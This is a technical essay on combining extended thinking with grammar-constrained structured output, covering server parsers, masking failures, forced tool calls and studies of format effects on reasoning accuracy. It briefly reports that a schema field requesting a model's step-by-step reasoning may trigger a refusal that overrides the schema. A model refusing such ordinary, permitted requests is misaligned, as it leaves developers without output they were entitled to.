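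For structured output, the most important assumption is that the grammar allows only finitely many outputs. A thinking phase violates this assumption because the grammar doesn't cover the thinking. A reasoning field violates it too. Lee and colleagues' JSON schema doesn't limit the length of the "reasoning" string, so it allows infinitely many outputs, and Banerjee and colleagues leave such grammars as an open question. The Turing machine construction should also work inside a string field, since the string can hold the same record of steps. In principle, a model with a reasoning field can then compute as much as a model with a thinking phase.

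Lee and colleagues cite the theorem as formal support for separating reasoning from formatting. It supports this for schemas that contain only an answer, but it can't explain the losses they measured, because all their mathematics schemas had room for reasoning. Their XML grammar shows how a format might interfere with reasoning without reducing the model's computing power. When enforced, it bans angle brackets from the reasoning text, so a model has to write "x is less than 3" instead of "x < 3". This might well disturb a model that usually works in symbols.

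If a schema requires the answer first, as "yes" or "no", and then an explanation of any length, the set of possible outputs is infinite, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply. But the answer still comes after a fixed number of tokens, so the same limit applies to it by the stacking argument.

Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't predict how much accuracy a model will lose. It concerns inputs of unlimited length, while every real model has a token limit. Taken literally, that limit makes the set of possible outputs finite even with thinking on. A model may also do badly on test tasks that are easy for a circuit. Picking out the last letters of four names requires only constant depth, so a transformer could in principle do it without writing out any steps. But LLaMA-3-8B did far worse on this task when Tam and colleagues asked for JSON, partly because of poor prompts.

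The results in *CRANE* vary as well. Banerjee and colleagues tested nine models on mathematical word problems, once letting them reason freely and once using constrained decoding to allow only the final expression. The theory applies equally to all nine models, but accuracy was between 0 and 8 points lower without the free reasoning, depending on the model.

The theorem's positive half is an even weaker guide to real models. It shows that a suitable transformer exists, with a vocabulary built for the particular Turing machine, but no one trained that transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their result doesn't directly imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. A trained model could have a long enough thinking phase and still fill it with faulty reasoning, which in the invented example would leave its accuracy at 5%.

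## How software keeps the format rules out of the thinking phase

A mask that starts after the thinking phase can't block any of the reasoning. To time this correctly, the software has to detect the end of the thinking while the model is still writing. The code and settings of open-source servers are public, so readers can trace a request through them.

### One request to an open server

Suppose a developer runs Qwen3-8B on vLLM and sends it the earlier train question, together with the schema that has a "reasoning" field and an "answer" field. The developer started the server with this command:

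```
vllm serve Qwen/Qwen3-8B --reasoning-parser qwen3
```

The last option selects a parser, code that detects where thinking begins and ends in the output of a particular family of models. vLLM has parsers for more than a dozen families.

The server first compiles the schema into a grammar. A grammar engine then works out which tokens can follow any partial output. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) describes how one such engine, XGrammar, builds a pushdown automaton, a machine with a set of states and a stack. The stack tracks open brackets so that nested objects close in the right order. The automaton reads bytes because one token can cover several characters, such as a quotation mark followed by a colon, and the engine should allow a token only if all of it fits.

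Compiling a schema into a grammar takes time, so services save the result. Anthropic keeps a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use and stops compiling any schema that takes more than 180 seconds.

At every step of constrained decoding, the server normally computes a mask from the grammar's current state, then updates that state with the token the model has just written. Both have to stop during the thinking phase. If only the masking stopped, the server would try to parse "The train covers" as the start of a JSON object and fail.

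After each step, the server checks the new tokens for the end-of-thinking marker. The marker has its own number in the model's vocabulary, so the server only has to compare numbers. Once the marker appears, the server turns on the mask. The grammar is still in its starting state because it has processed none of the thinking.

Write V for the whole vocabulary, y for the visible text so far, and G(y) for the tokens that the grammar allows after y. The model can then choose from:

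V, before the end marker appears

G(y), after the end marker appears

For the train question, the steps look like this:

| Text the model adds | Mask | State of the grammar |
|---|---|---|
| "2 h 15 min is 2.25 h, and 180 / 2.25 = 80." | Off | Start |
| End-of-thinking marker | Off | Start |
| `{` | On | Inside the object |
| The two fields and their values | On | Inside the object |
| `}` | On | Complete |

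To block a token, the software sets its score to minus infinity. After the final brace, the model can only end its output.

vLLM has worked this way since 2 March 2025, when its maintainers merged pull request 12955, a proposed code change from the contributor gaocegege (2025). Another open-source server has the same feature. SGLang's *Structured Outputs For Reasoning Models* gives an example in which the grammar allows only "Paris" or "London" as the answer. With a parser, the model can think for as long as it needs and then write one of those words. If the grammar applied from the start, that word would be the entire output.

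### The settings that control the switch

Several settings determine whether the model thinks and whether the grammar waits for it to finish:

| Setting | Software | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `--reasoning-parser` | vLLM and SGLang | Tells the server which end marker to look for |
| `enable_thinking` | vLLM | Turns thinking on or off in models that have this switch |
| `reasoning_effort` | vLLM | "low", "medium" and "high" turn thinking on, and "none" turns it off |
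| `thinking_token_budget` | vLLM | Ends the thinking after a set number of tokens |
| `enable_in_reasoning` | vLLM | Keeps the grammar active during thinking |
| `require_reasoning` | SGLang's native interface | Makes the model think before the constrained answer |

In vLLM, thinking is on by default for Qwen3 and off by default for Gemma 4. A developer who switches from Qwen3 to Gemma 4 and changes only the model and parser will therefore lose the thinking phase without getting an error. A setting in the request overrides the server's default, so a client can also turn thinking off on a server that normally has it on.

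The `enable_in_reasoning` setting is for unusual cases. One involved structural tags, which leave the text free until a trigger such as `<function=` appears and then apply a schema until the closing tag. In March 2026, CatherineSue (2026) proposed in vLLM pull request 37388 that the grammar track tokens during thinking without restricting them, but closed the request on 18 March after realising that `enable_in_reasoning` would do this.

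This setting should do little harm with a structural tag, because the grammar allows ordinary text until the trigger appears. But with a plain JSON schema, it would apply the mask to the whole thinking phase again, and the phase would no longer protect accuracy.

### How the protection can fail

The simplest mistake is to start the server without a parser. The server then has no end marker to wait for, so it applies the mask from the first token. With a JSON schema, the model has to open with a brace and fit any reasoning inside a field. The output will still be valid JSON, so a program that only checks the format won't detect the problem.

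The opposite failure can happen when a model skips thinking. Some models generate the marker that opens the thinking phase themselves, and can also answer directly without it. If the server waits for an end marker that never comes, the mask stays off and the format isn't enforced, and the developer isn't told.

Štulc and Drchal solve this at the first step. Their software allows the opening marker as well as every token that could begin a valid answer:

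first token ∈ {opening marker} ∪ G(empty text)

If the model generates the marker, the mask switches off until the thinking ends. Any other output starts the answer, so the mask stays on.

A model can have a parser without supporting structured output. vLLM lists JSON and regular expressions as supported formats for most of its thinking models, but lists neither for IBM's Granite 3.2.

The parser can also fail when the opening marker is missing. In December 2025, a user of vLLM's forum reported in *GLM 4.7-FP8 Reasoning Start Issues?* that GLM-4.7 had omitted the marker. When asked "Hello, how are you?", the model planned its reply in six steps, wrote the end marker and then answered. The parser found no reasoning and put everything, including the plan, in the content field.

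That request had no schema, so it shows only that the parser failed to separate the two parts. With a schema, a program reading the content field would have found six steps of planning before the JSON and failed to parse it. Whether a missing opening marker affects the mask depends on the parser. The example for DeepSeek R1 in vLLM's documentation checks only for the end marker, so it wouldn't be affected. A parser that takes a missing opening marker to mean there is no thinking could apply the mask immediately.

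Looking only for the end marker can also fail when a conversation has more than one turn. One function in the DeepSeek example checks whether the marker appears anywhere in the tokens it receives. If those tokens include thinking from an earlier turn, the function will find the old marker and report that the new thinking has already ended. The mask would then apply to all of the new thinking.

Servers that accept several tokens at once need extra handling where the thinking ends and the answer begins. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together. One accepted group might contain the last words of the thinking, the end marker and the word "Sure". The mask is still off when the server processes this group, so nothing blocks "Sure", even though a JSON answer can't start with it.

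To prevent this, the server has to find the marker's position within the group and check every later token against the grammar. The streaming check in vLLM's example reports only that the group contains the marker, which isn't enough. A related error can occur even if the tokens after the marker are valid. If the model has written the opening brace but the server hasn't passed it to the grammar, the grammar will require a second one.

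### When the thinking never ends

The mask also never switches on if the model reaches its token limit while still thinking. The response then has no visible answer for the schema to constrain.

Štulc and Drchal measured how often this happens on a task where any failure is easy to detect. They asked models to copy a text exactly while adding tags around certain parts, such as people's names. The mask allowed only the next piece of the text or a valid tag. If the decoder worked, removing the tags would always leave the original text.

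The tests used six open-weight models, with thinking turned off where possible and set to different amounts for some models. Each response could use up to 18,000 tokens. Of 255,312 constrained responses, 56 (0.022%) failed. With the same prompts but no mask, an average of about 35% of responses across the six datasets didn't reproduce the text. Masking had almost no effect on speed, at 19.5 tokens per second with the mask and 19.4 without.

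All 56 failures came from thinking models that didn't finish their output. Ten occurred on inputs of normal length, and the model never stopped thinking in any of them. The other 46 occurred when Štulc and Drchal joined 64 sentences into one long input. In 28 of those 46, the model finished thinking but ran out of tokens while writing the answer.

The overall rate understates the risk for a model that thinks a lot, because many of the responses came from models with thinking off. In the worst combination of model and settings, the thinking failed to end in 5.5% of responses to the long inputs. On inputs of normal length, the highest rate was 0.13%.

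A separate thinking budget reduces this risk because the server inserts the end marker itself when the budget runs out. vLLM also lets the developer add a sentence before that marker, such as one telling the model that it now has to give its solution, so that the thinking doesn't stop abruptly. The mask then switches on as usual, though the model may have to answer from unfinished reasoning.

### What commercial services allow

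The first commercial thinking models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, didn't support enforced schemas when they were released in September 2024, so developers could ask for JSON but had no guarantee of getting it. OpenAI's *Using chained calls for o1 structured outputs* (2024) suggested making two calls. In its example, o1-preview read a list of large American companies and chose three that could benefit from AI, then GPT-4o-mini put the answer into an enforced schema. The second model received only o1-preview's visible answer, so it couldn't use details that appeared only in o1-preview's thinking.

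Claude models can combine extended thinking and structured output in one response. According to Anthropic, the grammar applies to the model's direct output, not its thinking, and the grammar's state resets between sections. The service handles the boundary between thinking and output, so the developer doesn't have to choose a parser.

But a request for structured output doesn't guarantee that Claude will think first, because adaptive thinking lets it skip the phase. Developers can set an effort level from "low" to "max", but according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, no level guarantees a thinking phase. Claude also tends to think less as a conversation gets longer, and may skip thinking when it only has to process the result of a tool call.

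A developer who relies on the thinking phase to protect accuracy should therefore check that it took place. The usage data for each response includes the number of thinking tokens, even when the service hides the thinking text. Adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message makes thinking more likely.

Anthropic warns that when thinking is off, Claude Haiku 5.5 may skip a tool call it needs if the developer has also requested JSON. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call into its visible text when thinking is off, and that call never runs. It may also include internal tags in the text, and instructions not to think make this more common.

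Anthropic warns that a schema field asking for the model's thinking or step-by-step reasoning may lead to a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. A refusal takes priority over the schema, so the output may not match it. This could affect the two-field schema that Lee and colleagues used, because one of its fields is named "reasoning".

The grammar also may not enforce everything in the developer's original schema. Anthropic's structured outputs don't support numerical limits, for example. If a field has a minimum of 100, most of the company's client libraries move that limit into the field's description. The model is then told the minimum, but the mask doesn't block a smaller number. Some libraries check the response against the original schema afterwards.

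Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that organisations that manage their own encryption keys can't use structured outputs, and therefore the grammar, on these models. It tells them to remove the schema setting and check the output in their own code.

### Forced tool calls

Developers often use tool calls to get JSON, because the arguments of a tool call are structured output. They define a tool that does nothing and force the model to call it.

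PHP Boy Scout (2026), in *The model that wouldn't be forced*, describes a program that worked this way for months. The program gave Claude a single tool, `submit_response`, forced the model to call it, and then read the arguments from the call. The tool never ran, but the program added a fake result containing the word "recorded" after each call because Anthropic's service requires every tool call to have a result.

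The forced call also removes the thinking phase, and an older version of Anthropic's tool documentation explains why: the service writes the beginning of the model's message itself. The model therefore continues a tool call that has already started. Current Claude models handle forced calls in different ways:

| Claude models | Result of forcing a tool call |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, with extended thinking on | Error |
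| Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5, with adaptive thinking on | The call goes through, but without a thinking phase |
| Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 | Error on every request |

The problem in the middle row is the easiest to overlook because there is no error to alert the developer that something has to change. The developer has turned thinking on, the service accepts the request and the arguments look normal, but the model hasn't thought.

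For programs that only need JSON, Anthropic offers structured outputs, which keep the thinking phase available. PHP Boy Scout describes switching to them after Opus 5.5 rejected the forced call, and no longer needing the imaginary tool or its fake results. If the program needs a real tool, the developer can explain in the prompt when to call it and leave the choice to the model. The model can then think before the call, though it may not make the call. A separate strict setting makes the arguments follow the schema.

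GPT-4o-mini's score of 10% with a forced call shows how much accuracy this can cost. The model has no thinking phase, so the prose it writes before a tool call is the only place where it can reason freely. Fan compared four ways of answering the same 100 hard mathematics problems:

| How GPT-4o-mini answered | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 60 | 752 |
| JSON mode, with no particular schema | 51 | 436 |
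| Prompt with the full JSON schema | 34 | 852 |
| Forced tool call | 10 | 328 |

The gap between prose and JSON mode could be due to chance, but the 50-point gap between prose and the forced call is far too large for that. Fan attributes the larger gap to the model making the call without reasoning first.

The length of the output can't fully explain the result, because JSON mode used only about 100 tokens more and solved five times as many problems. A bare number doesn't take 328 tokens, so the model must have written something else in the arguments, perhaps including some working. If the answer came before the working, the order of the arguments might have mattered too. The test doesn't measure how much accuracy Claude Opus 5 would lose in the same position, though Opus 5 would also have to start with the call.

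When Fan made the tool call optional, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose to 57%, close to its score in prose. But it called the tool on only 8 of the 100 problems, so it would be useless to a program that depends on the call. The larger GPT-4o did better, writing both prose and a tool call on 70 problems. It solved 57% overall, about the same as its 56% in prose.

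## Whether thinking stays the same when a format is requested

Holding the grammar back doesn't take the format request f out of the prompt. For the request to leave the thinking r on a question q unchanged, this has to be true:

p(r | q, f) = p(r | q)

Nobody can test this equation directly, because a model can write so many different traces that the same one rarely appears twice. Researchers have to compare measurable features of the traces instead. Lee and colleagues measured the number of thinking tokens and the share of sentences that mention the format.

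### Thinking tokens on the same question

Lee and colleagues reasoned that if a format request diverted effort within the thinking phase, models would write more thinking tokens when asked for structured output. They paired the thinking from a freeform run and a structured run on the same question. Across more than 28,000 pairs, the two token counts correlated at r = 0.72.

For pairs of lengths a and b with averages ā and b̄, the usual formula is:

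r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

The correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and about 0 when the two thinking lengths have no linear relationship. A correlation of 0.72 means that questions that get a long thinking phase in freeform output usually get a long one in structured output too. That would be unlikely if a request for JSON made the model write a few standard lines of thinking and stop. But with thinking off, the format request usually shortened the visible reasoning.

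Lee and colleagues conclude that a question's difficulty determines how much a model thinks, and that the format matters little. This is a reasonable reading, but they inferred difficulty from the token counts themselves. The MATH problems come with difficulty levels, so one could check whether thinking grows with the level at the same rate in both conditions.

Verma also found that thinking length depends heavily on the problem, even when the prompt asks for a particular length. Verma told Qwen3-8B to keep its thinking under 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens on grade-school word problems. It averaged 433, 667 and 735 tokens, exceeding the two smaller limits and staying well under the largest. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 397, 479 and 565. Verma describes the lengths as converging on a value that the problem sets. Still, Qwen3-8B thought about 70% longer under the loosest limit than under the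 tightest, so the prompt did affect thinking length. A request that concerns only the answer might affect it less.

### What a correlation of 0.72 leaves open

With a correlation of 0.72, a straight line fitted to the freeform lengths accounts for about 52% of the variance in the structured lengths (0.72² ≈ 0.52). The other 48% comes from chance, the format or anything else that differs between the runs. Predictions from that line would be rough, with a typical error of √(1 − 0.72²), or about 69%, of the standard deviation of the structured lengths. If that standard deviation were 2,000 tokens, a prediction would typically be off by about 1,400.

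Correlation also can't detect a change that affects every question in proportion. In this invented example, one model halves its thinking whenever the prompt asks for JSON, and another keeps the same average but varies from question to question:

| Question | Freeform thinking tokens | JSON, every trace halved | JSON, same average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 500 | 700 |
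| 3 | 1,500 | 750 | 2,400 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 2,800 |
| Average | 1,600 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Correlation with freeform | | 1.00 | 0.72 |

Lee and colleagues' prediction was about whether models write more thinking tokens when a format is requested. Testing it requires the average difference in length, but they report the correlation (r) and the number of pairs without that difference. A model that halved its thinking on every problem would still have a perfect correlation, so their figure is compatible with no change in length, a general increase or a general decrease.

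Combining several models can produce a high correlation on its own. Suppose one model averages 2,000 thinking tokens and another averages 5,200, each with a standard deviation of 1,000. Suppose also that, within each model, the freeform length of a question has no bearing on its structured length. With equal numbers of pairs from both, the averages lie 1,600 tokens either side of the midpoint, and the combined correlation is:

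r = 1,600² / (1,600² + 1,000²) = 0.72

All of that correlation comes from one model being wordier than the other. Mixing tasks can produce a correlation in the same way if logic puzzles take more thinking than science questions. The real data surely also contain some agreement within models, but only separate correlations for each model and task would show how much.

The 28,000 pairs are also not fully independent, because many must share a freeform trace. Lee and colleagues' four test sets contain 1,698 questions in total, and each model answered each question once per condition. Even if all ten models had contributed, there would be at most 16,980 freeform traces.

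Lee and colleagues excluded every pair in which either side reached the 8,192-token limit. This was reasonable, because a count at the limit reflects the setting rather than how long the model would have thought. Verma once left thinking on by mistake in a freeform run, and the token limit cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from about 92% to 27.2%.

But excluding these pairs could also hide the largest effects. If a request for JSON makes a model repeat itself until it reaches the token limit, on a question it would otherwise finish in 3,000 tokens, that pair is dropped from the data. Many pairs may be missing for some models. OLMo 3 7B solved fewer logic puzzles with thinking on than with it off, even in freeform output, and a likely reason is that many traces reached the token limit. The exclusion doesn't necessarily inflate the correlation, however, because removing the longest traces narrows the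 range of lengths, which tends to lower it.

### How much of the scatter is chance

The lack of a second freeform run is the hardest gap to work around. Lee and colleagues took one sample per question in each condition at temperature 1.0, where tokens are drawn using the model's own probabilities. Two freeform runs on the same question would therefore also differ in length. Without knowing by how much, it is hard to tell whether 0.72 is high or low.

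Statisticians have a standard correction for this kind of noise. Write r_FS for the correlation between freeform and structured lengths, r_FF for the correlation between two freeform runs, and r_SS for the correlation between two structured runs. The correlation between the underlying average lengths is then roughly:

r_FS / √(r_FF × r_SS)

If repeated runs correlated at 0.75 in both conditions, the corrected correlation would be 0.96, and nearly all the disagreement between freeform and structured lengths would be due to chance. If they correlated at 0.95, the corrected correlation would be 0.76, and the format request would be changing which questions get the most thinking.

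Lee and colleagues' existing data may provide part of the answer, because they ran each format-requesting prompt both with and without enforcement. If the mask took effect only after the end marker, each pair of runs amounts to two attempts at the thinking under the same conditions, and correlating their thinking lengths would estimate r_SS. However, they used the same random seed throughout their vLLM experiments. A shared seed makes the software repeat some or all of its random choices, so the two attempts could be more alike than independent ones.

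### Mentions of the format

Two traces of equal length can have very different contents, so Lee and colleagues also searched the thinking for words such as "JSON", "XML", "format" and "structure". Some of these words turn up in ordinary mathematics and logic, and the freeform runs show how often. The figures are percentages of sentences in the thinking phase:

| Model | Structured output | Freeform output | Difference (points) |
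|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3.0 | 0.8 | +2.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.0 | 0.7 | +1.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron3-Nano | 3.0 | 0.6 | +2.4 |

Lee and colleagues calculated the differences before rounding, which is why Qwen3-8B shows no change.

These models don't appear to spend much of their thinking on format. In a trace of 200 sentences, Nemotron3-Nano would mention the format about six times when the prompt includes a format request and about once when it doesn't. That is still five times as often, and the two OLMo models also show clear increases, so the request has a small but visible effect on the thinking of half of the models.

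A small share of sentences could still have a large effect. A model might write "the reasoning field should be brief, so I'll skip the check", and follow that plan for the rest of the trace. Another mention, counted the same way, might be useful, such as a reminder at the end to put only the number in the answer field. An average of 3% could also mean a few mentions in every trace, or long discussions of JSON in a few traces and none in the others.

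The search can miss some work on the format. A model that drafts `{"answer": "80 km/h"}` in its thinking has started on the layout without using any of the four words above. More importantly, a model can change its method without commenting on it. On the earlier train question, the model might convert the time to 2.25 hours and divide in one trace, but divide 180 km by 135 minutes and multiply by 60 in another. The traces would be about the same length, with no mention of a format in either. Both methods give 80 km/h here, but on a harder problem one method may be much more prone to error.

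The number of format mentions also doesn't track the accuracy loss that remains with thinking on. SmolLM3-3B's thinking contains no more format mentions than it does for freeform output, but the model still loses about 3 points on MATH-500. Nemotron3-Nano has the largest increase in mentions but loses almost nothing on the same problems.

### Instructions about the thinking itself

Reasoning models seldom follow instructions about how to write their thinking, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026). *ReasonIF* (2025), which tested other models, similarly reports that many appear to follow instructions in the visible answer but often fail to do so in their thinking.

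For *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025), researchers asked open-weight models to begin their thinking with the sentence "I am a large language model." On the GPQA science questions, Qwen3-8B did this slightly more than half the time, and only one other model did it more than half the time. Qwen3-14B wrote the sentence at the start of its visible answer instead. If models tend to apply instructions to the visible answer, a request for JSON may have little effect on their thinking.

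This explanation is plausible but indirect. A developer who asks for JSON isn't telling the model how to think, so the model has no instruction about thinking to disobey. An instruction can also affect a model that doesn't fully follow it. In Verma's study, Qwen3-8B exceeded the 256-token limit but thought less than it did under the looser limits.

### Repeated samples and differences within each model

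Huang (2026), in *Shorter Is Not Cheaper*, avoided several of these problems by sampling each task three times per format and comparing the formats separately for each model. Each of the 20 tasks was to explain a subject, such as binary search, pendulums or the Monty Hall problem, with an animation. In one condition, the model wrote a web page in HTML and JavaScript. In the other, it wrote a JSON document in ExplainSpec, a language Huang designed, and separate software turned the document into an animation. The task description was the same in both conditions, but the ExplainSpec prompt also included the language's rules.

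The three Claude models ran at the lowest of their effort settings, at which they can skip the thinking phase. Qwen3-14B ran with thinking on. The table covers 60 first attempts per model and format:

| Model | Responses with thinking, web page | Responses with thinking, JSON | Median thinking tokens, web page | Median thinking tokens, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | 51 | 0 | 402 |
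| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12 | 53 | 0 | 933 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 56 | 60 | 2,454 | 4,710 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60 | 60 | 3,370 | 3,686 |

All three Claude models thought considerably more before writing JSON. Opus did so on 17 of the 20 tasks and Sonnet on 15, and each thought less on only one. Haiku's median amount of thinking nearly doubled. If Haiku's thinking had doubled on every task, the correlation between the two formats would have been 1, and correlation alone would have shown no effect of format.

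Huang had not planned this analysis of the Claude models in advance, so its results are exploratory. For Qwen3-14B, Huang predicted more thinking for JSON before running the experiment, but the data didn't confirm it. The median ratio across tasks was 1.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.33, which includes both no change and a third more thinking. Qwen3-14B thought 57% more for JSON on the algorithm tasks and 24% less on the network protocol tasks, but each figure comes from only a handful of tasks, so these differences may be due to chance.

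The experiment can't show how a plain request for JSON affects thinking, because a web page is also a structured output. ExplainSpec was also new to the models, while they had seen a great deal of JavaScript in training. Many of their errors came from JavaScript habits that ExplainSpec doesn't allow. The extra thinking may therefore have gone into learning a new language, which a schema with two text fields wouldn't require. Huang leaves open why the Claude models responded so differently from Qwen3-14B.

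Even so, the Claude results are a good reason not to extend Lee and colleagues' finding to every model and format. Lee and colleagues switched thinking on or off themselves, so they did not test how a model decides whether to think. A Claude model with adaptive thinking can make that decision, and the requested output seems to affect it. In Huang's tests, the unfamiliar JSON format made thinking more likely, which should help protect accuracy. Whether a short, familiar schema has the same effect is unknown.

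### Testing what the thinking contains

Huang's design would transfer easily to ordinary questions. A researcher could run each question several times with freeform output and several times with a JSON request, then calculate the ratio of average thinking lengths for each model. The repeated runs would also supply the missing correlations, r_FF and r_SS. To deal with the token limit, the researcher could report how often runs in each condition reach it, since a difference would also be an effect of the format.

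A request for JSON could change the content of the thinking without changing its length. One way to check is to extract the answer the model reaches in its thinking, before it writes any output, and compare it across runs. A model sampled at temperature 1.0 will sometimes reach different answers to the same question, so the test needs a baseline from pairs of freeform runs. Suppose two freeform runs reach the same answer on 85% of questions. If a freeform run and a JSON run agree on 84%, the request has probably changed the answers very little. If they agree on only 70%, it has changed them a good deal, even if the traces are equally long and never mention JSON.

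A more direct test is to swap the traces. The researcher collects thinking from the freeform prompt and the JSON prompt, then inserts each trace after each prompt, which gives four combinations. For each one, the researcher adds the end marker and lets the model write the visible answer. The accuracies below use the invented numbers from earlier. The JSON request lowers the share of sound traces from 90% to 80%, and writing JSON lowers the chance that a sound trace leads to a correct answer from 98% to 88%. A faulty trace still leads to a correct answer 5% of the time.

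| Source of the thinking | Freeform answer (%) | JSON answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeform prompt | 88.7 | 79.7 |
| JSON prompt | 79.4 | 71.4 |

The full format tax is 88.7 − 71.4, or 17.3 points. Giving the JSON prompt a trace from the freeform prompt recovers 8.3 of them, which is the part due to worse thinking. The other 9.0 points are lost when the model turns its thinking into JSON. If p(r | q, f) equalled p(r | q), the JSON prompt would score the same with either trace, apart from sampling error, regardless of the traces' lengths and keywords.

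The swap is practical only on models with downloadable weights. A freeform trace might also end with "I'll explain this in a short paragraph", leaving the model to write JSON just after planning to write prose. Any loss from that mismatch would look like a problem with writing JSON, so the researcher should check whether the result holds for traces without such plans.

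## From finished thinking to a structured answer

A model that has reached the right answer by the end of its thinking phase still has to write that answer in the required format. The server switches the mask on at this point, so the model may have to write tokens it would rarely have chosen. Even without a mask, it may miscopy its result or overlook part of the format instructions.

### How masking changes the next token

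Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, locate the danger in how much probability the mask removes. Write h for everything the model has in front of it: the prompt, the thinking and the visible text so far. As before, G(y) is the set of tokens that the grammar allows after the visible text y. The total probability that the model gives to those tokens is the feasible mass, α:

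α = Σ p(v | h), summed over the tokens v in G(y)

The mask sets every other token to zero and divides the rest by α:

p_masked(v | h) = p(v | h) / α if v is in G(y), and 0 if it is not

Every allowed token becomes 1/α times as likely. Reddy and colleagues measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average logarithm of that ratio. Since the ratio is the same for every allowed token, the distortion at this step is log(1/α).

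A JSON answer has to start with an opening brace. If the model was about to write "The answer is" and gave the brace a probability of 0.02, the distortion is ln(1/0.02) = 3.91 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the model has just read a draft of the answer and gives the brace a probability of 0.95, the distortion falls to ln(1/0.95) = 0.05 nats. The distortion of a whole output is the expected sum over its steps, so a format with many unlikely brackets and field names can have a large total distortion.

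One example in the paper is the question "If 3(2x − 1) = 81, what is x?", with a schema that has a single "answer" field. The correct answer is 14, but under the mask the model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. It gave 27 a probability of 0.46 and spread much of the rest over other numbers, including 28, the value of 2x. The feasible mass was near zero for the first few tokens and never reached 0.53. When the model first wrote a free-text draft, it gave 14 a probability of almost 1.

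This example doesn't show that the low feasible mass caused the mistake. The format leaves the model almost no choice before the answer itself, so the mask can't favour 27 over 14. The mask brings the model to `{"answer": "` with nothing worked out, but the model would be in the same position if it had written those characters without the mask. In Fan's tests, which used no mask, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 17% with an answer-only schema. The draft supplied the missing working, as a thinking phase would.

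### Drafts and feasible mass

Reddy and colleagues propose a remedy that uses two calls. The first call answers in free text, and the second reads the question and the draft and writes the structured output under a mask. They tested it on six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, none with a thinking phase, and counted an answer only if it was both correct and valid. Average accuracy over four datasets rose from 32.9% with a mask alone to 43.5% with a draft. The extra call added little time, with Qwen2.5-7B taking 1.78 minutes for all of MATH-500 instead of 1.57.

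Part of the gain comes from the extra tokens. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 15.0% without a draft to 38.2% with one. When both methods had the same total of 600 tokens, it rose only from 14.0% to 17.4%.

Drafts raised the feasible mass in all six models, but the models with the largest increases didn't gain the most accuracy. In Llama-3.2-1B, feasible mass rose from 0.46 to 0.82, by far the largest increase, while accuracy rose by 6 points. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, feasible mass rose only from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy rose by nearly 20 points. Across individual drafts, Reddy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between the logarithm of the feasible mass and a correct result. But when they selected from five drafts, majority vote worked better than feasible mass, by 3 points in one model and 4 in another.

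In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) compared eight ways of choosing tokens on six benchmarks, without format masks. Models were often right on the questions they answered with high probability, but switching to a method that produced more probable text didn't reliably improve accuracy. Reducing the distortion from a format mask brings the output closer to what the model would have written without the mask, which may still be wrong.

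A correct draft doesn't guarantee a correct final answer either. In four models, between 73% and 84% of the correct drafts stayed correct after the second call, and at most 3.3% of the wrong ones became correct. Some of the losses may come from JSON escaping. An answer such as `\frac{14}{3}` needs a double backslash inside a JSON string. With only one, the program reads `\f` as a page-break character, followed by `rac{14}{3}`. The mask can't prevent this, because `\f` is valid JSON.

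### A thinking model under a mask

The result that bears most directly on extended thinking comes from a small version of DeepSeek R1 with 1.5 billion parameters. Reddy and colleagues ran it on MATH-500 in three ways:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Thinking, then an unstructured answer | 63.2 |
| Thinking, then an answer under a mask | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 draft, then a masked answer from Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.6 |

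They conclude that a mask can substantially reduce accuracy even when it starts after the thinking ends. A drop of 12 points is 60 problems out of 500, which is far too many to be chance, but the cause is harder to establish.

The first and second rows differ in both format and mask, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Doing so would require a run that requested JSON after thinking without enforcing it. The third row uses a different model for the second call. Qwen2.5-1.5B may be better at writing JSON than a model that DeepSeek trained mainly to reason, in which case the benefit comes from changing the model and not from the separate draft.

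The 62.6% is also surprisingly high. In the earlier test of drafts, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept 78.5% of the correct ones correct and repaired 3.3% of the wrong ones. At those rates, drafts that are right 63.2% of the time would lead to this accuracy:

0.632 × 0.785 + 0.368 × 0.033 = 0.508

That is almost exactly the thinking model's score under a mask. Instead, the second model preserved nearly everything. DeepSeek R1's drafts may be easier to convert, or the schema may have been simpler, but we can't tell from the figures.

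Lee and colleagues report the missing comparison for six larger models, testing each with and without a mask on the JSON answer, with the same prompt and thinking on. On MATH-500, the mask lowered accuracy by an average of 0.5 points when the prompt contained both the schema and examples. The effect ranged from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 2.6. With the other two prompts, the average losses were 0.3 and 1.5 points. SmolLM3-3B, the smallest of the six, lost between 1.4 and 3.4 points. The loss may well be larger in a model half that size, but a 12-point loss is not typical of masking after thinking.

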